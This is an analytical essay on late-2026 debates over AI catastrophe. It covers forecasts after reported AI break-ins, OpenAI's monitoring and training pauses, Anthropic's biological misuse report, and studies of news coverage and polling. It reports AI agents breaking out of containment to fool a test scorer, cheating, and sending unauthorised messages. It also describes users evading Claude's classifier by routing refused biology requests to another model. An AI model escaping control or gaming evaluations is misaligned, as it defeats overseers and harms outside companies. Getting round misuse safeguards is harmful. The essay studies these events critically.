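Shortly before the resignation, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had published a personal forecast, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, measured from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. Like Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, she mixed direct knowledge with prediction.

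| Person | What they could know first-hand | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | How two companies train models, and what colleagues told him | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Amodei | What Anthropic's unreleased models can do | Agents that might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year, without more work on safeguards |
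| Cotra | What the agents did and wrote during the break-in | Agents probably able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months |

The testimony in the middle column is useful to outsiders because they can't easily get it elsewhere. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan probably deserved more attention than his percentage, since he would be among the first to know if one existed. Coxon could report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed it for one senior colleague, but neither had counted how many people agreed.

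Nobody can observe the events in the last column. Hubinger's figure is easy to confuse with the 10% from the AI Impacts survey, but it is a much more alarming claim because, unlike the survey question, it covers only extinction and only the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. He may have good reasons for the figure, but readers can't check it without a calculation.

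Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" has a similar problem, because no one has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The step from cheating on a test to seizing control of a company is also what is in dispute. The rest of Cotra's forecast is more useful because it has a date, around the end of February 2027. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, but it depends on companies not improving their safeguards. As with his biological forecast of 2023, a quiet year would therefore not prove him wrong.

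### How the route into the news had changed

In early 2023, reporters had little to show readers except a chatbot's strange output and the opinions of famous people. The one dramatic example, a drone that killed its operator, never happened. In 2026 the incidents came first, then the technical reports and then the warnings. Security experts had long said that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident, and in July Fortune (2026) asked whether one had now happened. When Coxon resigned, PBS reminded its audience of the summer's break-ins.

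Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many others had not. The break-ins probably explain much of it. Coxon was also a different kind of messenger from Hinton, a celebrated scientist whose resignation appeared in The New York Times. Few people had heard of Coxon, and he posted his announcement himself from a park bench in San Francisco, without needing an editor to decide that it was news.

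The companies had also changed since the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI had paused some of its training three weeks before Coxon resigned. Critics who called the September warnings a distraction therefore had to account for the fact that companies were acting on them, at least briefly.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction had improved much less than the evidence for loss of control. Agents that break into a company to fool a scorer show that developers can fail to contain their models, but they reveal little about whether such agents would or could kill everyone. Coxon told CBS News that a very advanced intelligence would be "smart enough to kill us", which describes an ability but doesn't explain how it would happen. Much of the public argument that month jumped from the break-in to human extinction and, like the arguments of 2023, left out the steps in between.

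### The response, and what binds anyone

Companies and governments responded quickly, but mostly with promises and proposals.

| Measure | What it would do | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Stop some work on its strongest models | No, OpenAI chose when to start and stop |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Create internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |
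| San Francisco lawsuit, 12 November | Block further development of the most advanced models | Only if a court orders it |
| "Manchester Compact", proposed 30 November | Set international principles on human control | No, it is a proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, proposed 30 November | Restrict how far AI may exceed human ability | No, it is a proposal |
| European Commission's planned investigations, reported 4 December | Examine whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke EU law | Yes, the law allows fines and limits on sales |

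OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now required monitoring of the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they were trained or tested with software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff had to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

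Less than four weeks later, a research model gained limited internet access again. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The second pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to react, but that the August repairs had not been enough.

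The American government preferred voluntary measures. Reuters reported that in early August the White House discussed a voluntary cybersecurity testing scheme with AI companies and exempted models that anyone can download, although their safeguards are the easiest to remove. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a bill by two members of Congress that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The vetoed SB 1047 included a similar requirement.

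President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Super Intelligence" in the Accord's title is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, and does not mean that the administration had adopted Yudkowsky's view of the future. The Accord was still a noticeable change from Vance's speech in Paris the year before.

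The government already had a more forceful tool in export controls. In June, before any of the break-ins became public, the Trump administration used them to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Lawfare. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. They let officials act quickly, but Congress did not design them to decide whether a model is safe.

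The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests. That argument seems strongest for OpenAI's main model, which it never meant to sell, but the break-in still harmed an outside company.

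In the San Francisco lawsuit, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to be careful about such warnings, which counts against the theory that the warnings are free publicity.

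Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and plans to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. An agreed disclosure rule would fill a gap, given how Google's cases became public. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

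On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If a model gave the two words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be:

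1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

A lower number means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that companies can calculate without waiting for a model to do something dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious after the summer's events, because OpenAI had found that the agents' cheating and unauthorised messages increased during this kind of training.

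## The dispute over Anthropic's biological misuse report, September 2026

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned and two days before Amodei's letter, Anthropic published evidence about the other scenario, engineered pandemics. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is mostly about spies, fraudsters and arms engineers who used Claude, but one chapter describes five cases in which scientists sought help with research that "could support biological weapons development". Earlier evidence on AI and biology had come mainly from tests and from trials with volunteers, while these cases involved real users working on their own projects. Anthropic believed that no private company had published anything like it.

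### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

In all five cases, people had used American servers, resellers or disposable accounts to get around the controls that keep Claude out of certain countries. Anthropic's main safeguard for biology, a classifier program that scans conversations and blocks dangerous ones, stopped less than most of the coverage suggested.

| Research | What worried Anthropic | What the safeguards did |
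|---|---|---|
| Changing chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spreads more easily and evades immunity | A military research institute was to do the work | Blocked the request for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The plan included airborne spread in animals | Kept the researcher to two weak models |
| Finding out how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The laboratory had links to a state, and the request came through a reseller | Let it through, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
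| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Some of them could paralyse people | Let nearly all of it through |
| Redesigning toxins | The researcher wanted progress reports to be vague about which toxins | Let nearly all of it through |

The chikungunya case revealed the most about evasion. After the classifier blocked the application in May, Anthropic traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developer had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for rerouting biology questions, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce needless refusals. In *Anthropic report*, the infectious-disease physician Céline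 Gounder (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not say which model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help, such as data analysis and suggestions for study design. The company thought the project was at a very early stage, but inferred from the labels on sequencing data that the group probably had samples of the virus.

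Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, along with technical details. It said it did "not assert that they intended harm" and that naming them could put them in danger. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's uncertainty about the scientists' aims was another reason. Withholding these identifying details is fair to the scientists, but it prevents outside experts from checking the institutional links that made Anthropic suspicious.

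### The headlines

Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence that worrying states support research with possible military uses, and that the people doing this research routinely evade Anthropic's controls. It said the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Bettelheim and Owens quoted that last point in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), but many other journalists described something closer to a foiled plot.

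Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* present it as fact that the research was for weapons. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, does too, although the summary under it mentions only "potentially dangerous biological research". Other outlets were more cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) refers to misuse that "could have supported" biological weapons, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* refers to "possible" weapons development.

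Even careful journalists tended to write that Anthropic had "blocked" the attempts. Anthropic eventually banned accounts, but its classifier had blocked the work outright in only one of the five cases. Gounder's subheading, in which Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats", makes the safeguards look more effective than they were.

Retellings also changed the science. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to alter the viruses so that they could better evade immune defences. The application proposed nearly the opposite, which was to delete a gene and show that this weakened the virus in mice. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, likewise describes all five users as wanting help with "enhancing pathogens or toxins". In Japan, the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to a biological weapon") referred back to the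 40,000 toxic molecules of 2022, which were chemicals and did not involve Claude.

Anthropic deserves some of the blame. Its report begins with "threat actors" using Claude for "malicious activity", and it places biologists whom Anthropic did not accuse of anything next to a team in Yemen building guided rockets. A reader who saw only the introduction would reasonably assume that the biologists were threat actors too.

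### Why a chat log seldom settles intent

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve medicine or weapons. The orthopoxvirus project is an example. A scientist who finds the gene that lets a virus hide from the immune system can remove it, and the weakened virus may be a step towards a vaccine, but an attacker could learn from the same finding which gene to keep. The bird flu project revives the 2011 dispute over whether such knowledge helps health officials or attackers more.

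Toxins are also hard to judge. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny doses of it to treat migraine. The stated aim of the venom project in Anthropic's fourth case was to find painkillers and antidepressants, and nothing in the published account shows that this was false.

Anthropic argues that a chat log can look innocent even when it comes from a weapons programme. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The historical point is sound, but the argument makes suspicion hard to refute. If a weapons programme and a vaccine programme would produce the same innocent-looking questions, the questions are not much evidence for either.

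The scientists' secrecy is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, though it seems more suspicious. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, whatever their purpose. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that concealment could indicate a weapons programme or scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. He also noted that all the pathogens were existing public-health threats in some part of the world, and that the American military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. He would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether the research belonged to one.

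In the toxin case, the instruction to keep progress reports vague is harder to explain by the researcher's location. A researcher who only wanted to get past Anthropic's regional block had no need to obscure the toxins in reports on a national research programme. But scientists sometimes keep unpublished work confidential because they fear others will publish the result first.

### What the five cases can establish

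The cases are good evidence of demand for American AI models among scientists with links to governments. These scientists went through resellers or hid where they were to get access, and some used the models for work on dangerous viruses. The developer who served the virologists thought their business was worth restoring within days of a ban. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were worrying, and it chose the published cases because they were notable, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such research is.

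The cases provide little evidence about uplift. There was no comparison group, and Anthropic itself judged that Claude gave only clerical help on bird flu. Drafting a grant application in an hour might save a scientist weeks of writing, but writing applications is not what prevents a laboratory from making a weapon. The venom and toxin projects may have gained more, since Anthropic describes some of the help across its cases as true research assistance.

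The users in Anthropic's report were scientists who already had training and, in at least some cases, laboratories, so their activity also did not test the usual pandemic scenario, in which AI helps beginners. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years. The chief threat they named was help for less skilled people and states.

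The five cases also do not reveal a weapons programme, and Koblentz thought it would be a leap to read them that way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, but that is no reason to assume that a particular virologist works for one.

### How the experts divided

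*Science* magazine asked in its headline whether the report was a chilling warning or an overreaction. Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary biologist at Scripps Research, thought it was an overreaction. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) quotes him as writing that many of the examples were "just basic research" with scary-sounding names. He told *Science* that he was concerned about companies that "can decide whether they think that type of research should go on" and then shut it down.

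Basic research isn't necessarily safe. Fouchier and Kawaoka's ferret experiments were basic research, and flu scientists themselves suspended that kind of work for a year. Andersen's objection to companies' power is stronger but too broad. Anthropic closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, not because of the biology. It cannot stop a foreign laboratory's experiment by refusing to help write it up. But it can withhold a useful tool from an entire field. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, which affected honest biologists far more often than dishonest ones.

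According to Honigsbaum, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told Carl Zimmer of The New York Times that the net effect on biosecurity "right now" was "modest". This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that the threat was not imminent. Endy and Anthropic may still disagree about the next few years, since Anthropic expects more capable models to have a larger effect.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen was much harsher, accusing "AI people" on X of wanting the public to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody would examine the safety of their products. She called this an attempt to evade regulation. In October she developed the point in a satire, Rasmussen (2026), *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, which retells the summer's AI break-ins as a series of leaks from virology laboratories. The satire implies that the public would demand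 outside oversight of any virologist who behaved like this. She writes that virologists already answer to regulators at several levels.

The satire is effective because the comparison is largely fair, but the charge that Anthropic's motive was evasion fits the record badly. Amodei had asked in June for mandatory outside testing of models for biological and other dangers, and the report led people to demand more regulation of AI companies. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complained to Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

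Gounder ended her post "very, very worried", more because of the law than because of Claude. She wrote that no American law had required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish the cases. That is nearly right. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans, but each company decides what its plan contains. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University credited Anthropic with catching the attempts, then called it "more serious bad news" that no American policy required anyone to assess frontier models for such risks.

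Some scientists did not take a side. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina considered whether that month's warnings were accurate, a way to promote a share sale, or a distraction. She wrote that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle of it all".

Andersen and Inglesby disagree about how alarming the cases are, but both have reason to object to a private company deciding what counts as dangerous biology when outsiders cannot examine its evidence. A panel of scientists bound to secrecy could have reviewed the withheld details and published an opinion. That would have shown whether independent experts shared Anthropic's suspicions, though it would not have settled what the users intended.

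### Which remedies depend on AI being dangerous

Anthropic's preferred remedy is vetted access. Biologists would have to show who they are and where they work before using the most capable models for sensitive research, and the company would keep enough data to detect misuse. This would restore access for many honest scientists whom a blanket block shuts out. Vetting would work less well against a state, which can supply a respectable institution and a plausible project. It would not address models that anyone can download, or a competitor that accepts the requests Claude refuses. If AI turns out to add little to the risk, scientists will have given up time and privacy for a small benefit.

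Testing models before release also makes sense mainly if AI might be dangerous, but it helps determine whether it is. Bettelheim and Owens suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, could be the focus of a government review.

Screening synthetic DNA orders would be worthwhile even if chatbots had never answered questions about viruses. It is most useful against a lone attacker who has to buy materials. It would probably have made little difference to the bird flu group if Anthropic was right that the researchers already had the virus.

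Disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity have a broader justification, because they also help against natural outbreaks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published the month before, covers detection, tracing attacks to their source and recovery as well as AI safeguards. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for similar layered defenses after scientists used AI to help produce new viruses. Layered defenses make sense here because the classifier that stopped the chikungunya application let the toxin work through.

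Oversight of the research itself would address the danger in the laboratory, regardless of how the scientist wrote the proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter controls on dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2026 the White House published a policy for "stopping" high-risk life sciences research. Honigsbaum says the policy makes such experiments harder for scientists who study pathogens with pandemic potential, and links it to fears that Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Gounder still listed federal rules on risky research among the gaps in September 2026.

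Stricter American rules could reduce the chance of an accident in an American laboratory, with or without AI. They would have had little effect on the cases Anthropic reported, because the scientists worked in countries where Claude is not available. Their own governments would be responsible for overseeing them, and some of those governments were paying for the research. The treaty that bans biological weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspectors to check on those governments.

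## What news counts, experiments and polls show

The distraction argument is weaker if catastrophe takes up little of the news. Researchers have counted articles in many countries, and when they counted extinction separately, it got much less coverage than the main present harms.

### How much coverage catastrophe received

The largest count is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm or risk and to sort the harms into categories.

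| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, advice on chemical or biological weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
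| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. Privacy and discrimination each had a share of about 13%, nearly twice that of existential risks. Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, or roughly 35 a month across 157 outlets. That is less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection.

Stories about catastrophe therefore did not dominate the coverage. Existential risks got nearly four times as much coverage as environmental ones, so critics who worry about pollution have a stronger complaint than those who worry about bias. But the small number of stories about pollution doesn't show that stories about extinction took their place.

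Diakopoulos had criticised sensational coverage of AI in 2023, so he and his colleagues were unlikely to be looking for evidence that the problem was small. Their count is incomplete, because paywalls and missing pages limited them to about a quarter of the articles they had identified. It probably under-represents newspapers that charge readers, such as The New York Times, which published both the Bing transcript and the news of Hinton's resignation.

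GPT-4o was also mediocre at classifying harms. The researchers tested it on 1,060 harms that two of them had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They then reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples the two had found. Even if it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly flagged none, the true share would be only about 10%.

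Allaham and colleagues also found that existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

The count is much less informative about engineered pandemics, because advice on biological weapons shares a category with child abuse images, hateful speech and violent content. The whole category reached only 8.3%, and coverage of AI and biological weapons was presumably a small part of that.

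### How the categories affect the result

The same three researchers published a second study that year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers the same period and draws on the same news database as the first, so it is not independent confirmation. It compares 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using a standard MIT list of seven risk categories.

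That list has no separate category for existential risk. The nearest one, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. It also includes ordinary faults, so that figure doesn't measure coverage of rogue AI, which made up about 7% of coverage worldwide in the first study. In the examples that Allaham and colleagues give, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break.

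Counts of present harms need the same caution, because a category can include articles about something other than the harms that Gebru and other critics care about. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning ones. But some of the right-leaning articles were about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, or about chatbots being unfair to conservatives.

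### Opinion pages in Sweden

Opinion writers can choose their subjects more freely than reporters can, so they might be expected to write more about catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 pieces that mentioned AI, 74 were mainly about it. Three academics read those 74 and decided whether each one's main argument concerned a long-term risk (defined as hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk or no risk.

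Eleven pieces were about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about neither. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and most of the additional pieces about risk were about short-term risk. No politician, charity or computer scientist wrote any of the long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. A few persistent people can therefore account for much of what readers see about extinction, at least in a small country.

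The Swedish collection also includes an article about extinction that may have prompted coverage of present harms rather than displacing it. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten ran a piece accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published what looks like a reply, under a headline that means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who helped write the second piece, also worked on the study and left the coding of that piece to a colleague.

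The study includes only 74 pieces from more than two decades, too few to support fine distinctions. It also doesn't cover news reporting, which is what most people read.

### Why a small share can still be prominent

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". British newspapers had published about 200 since 2007, or roughly one a month across the national press. The search would have missed articles that used "extinction" or "wipe out humanity", so the true number of articles about the risk is higher. It also didn't count all articles about AI, so it can't show what share of them mentioned existential risk.

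But Nerlich also wrote that AI as an existential risk had become "a major talking point" by the end of May, and described two cartoons joking about it. A subject can be prominent even if it makes up a small share of articles, because a front-page story and a paragraph on the business pages each count as one article, though far more people notice the first.

Timing also affects how prominent extinction seems in the news. Suppose a newspaper prints 500 articles a year that mention harm from AI, and 36 of them mention extinction, about the same share as in the 27-country study. If 20 of those 36 appear in one fortnight, when the newspaper prints 40 articles on AI's harms, half of that fortnight's coverage of those harms mentions extinction. A reader who remembers the fortnight and a researcher who counts the whole year could reasonably disagree about whether extinction dominated. Spring 2023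 probably looked like that fortnight to many people.

Prominence also depends on how journalists write about other subjects. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of how The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that comparisons with nuclear weapons or the climate were common in all three newspapers. An article about regulation can contain such a comparison, but a coder would still file it under regulation.

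Magalhães and Smit found less simple hype than critics of journalism tend to assume. They thought the newspapers' main fault was treating AI as inevitable, though with an uncertain outcome. Magalhães said this served the interests of large technology companies and left too little room for people who want to resist the technology. Unlike the distraction argument, this criticism could apply as much to stories about present harms as to stories about extinction.

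All of these counts end by October 2024, so they don't cover September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Catastrophe's share of coverage that month was probably higher than 7%. The stories would also be harder to classify, because the summer's break-ins were both present harms to real companies and evidence about loss of control.

### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether even a few frightening stories change what readers worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports their three online experiments, which divided 10,800 people into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a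 control group read none.

The headlines came from real news stories. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not influence the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of bringing about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

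The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi added the separate questions about likelihood and impact after the first experiment because their capability question had mixed the two.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

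| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four apparent effects, so they applied a stricter standard. By that standard, only three of the eight changes in the table are significant, and all three are increases. The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also made people think it more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of a distraction effect. In the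 third experiment, neither change was significant on a ten-point version of the capability questions.

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened. The fall was 0.42 points, with a P value of 0.051 after the correction, so it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not repeat the result. Calculations from its published figures suggest the true effect there could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

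That makes a large distraction effect unlikely among Americans. But half the people in the second experiment were British and the third included no Britons, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion should not be "either-or".

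### What a survey experiment cannot settle

People answering a survey can rate both dangers nine out of ten, because worrying more about one doesn't require worrying less about the other. But an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, so their results provide very little evidence about whether newsrooms, donors or legislatures shift their attention, which is what many critics mean by distraction.

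Ranking questions come closer to that kind of choice, because only one item can come first. The first two experiments included some, but the article reports results only for ratings.

The study also didn't test the critics' fear that people read about extinction instead of discrimination, because Hoes and Gilardi compared reading about extinction with reading nothing about AI. If an editor drops an investigation into biased hiring software to run a warning about extinction, readers miss the investigation, regardless of how they would have answered a survey afterwards.

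Researchers could test newsrooms directly by comparing how many stories they ran about discrimination or working conditions in weeks with and without a big extinction story. They would have to adjust for the overall growth in AI coverage, which would otherwise hide a shift from one topic to another.

The experiments were also brief. Participants answered after reading five headlines, while newspaper readers may see such headlines for years. By 2024 many participants, including people in the control group, must have already come across warnings of extinction. That would make the headlines' effect look smaller than it would have been in 2022.

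### What a single article can do

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, found larger effects in April 2023. It surveyed 350 Americans before and after each read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. Yudkowsky's Time article raised the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4 points.

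Average increases in concern ranged from 0.7 points on a ten-point scale for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for items from The Economist and CNN. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust, which is plausible, but the items also differed in their arguments, their length and the people they quoted.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the same questions just before and just after seeing an article about extinction, so many must have guessed its purpose. The Observatory also didn't check whether the concern lasted, or whether it reduced concern about anything else.

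Before participants read anything, the Observatory asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 6.9% mentioned AI, and in April 2023, 12.3% of a different group did. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. Even just after the pause letter, nearly nine in ten participants did not mention AI unprompted.

### How the question changes the answer

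That same spring, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. About one person in eight thought of AI without a prompt, while 46% expressed concern when a pollster named it. The samples differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Later polls produced an even wider range. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll four months earlier by the online magazine The Argument, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

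| Question | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name three events that could cause human extinction | April 2023 | 12% mentioned AI |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Spring 2023 | 46% concerned |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | May and June 2026 | 27% thought so |
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% concerned |

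People can be somewhat concerned that something could happen and still think it unlikely. Most people who own a smoke alarm think this way about fire. Both figures are therefore correct, though a campaigner who wants to show that the public fears extinction will quote the 73%, and one who wants to show the opposite will quote the 27%.

Far fewer voters still consider AI a top issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named it as one of their top two. Jain reports that 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of people who thought AI was likely to end humanity therefore called it a top issue, barely more than the 6% of voters overall.

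The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because people can care about an issue they rank third or fourth. But three years of warnings had done very little to set the public agenda. The poll took place before the public knew about the AI break-ins, and the answer may have changed since.

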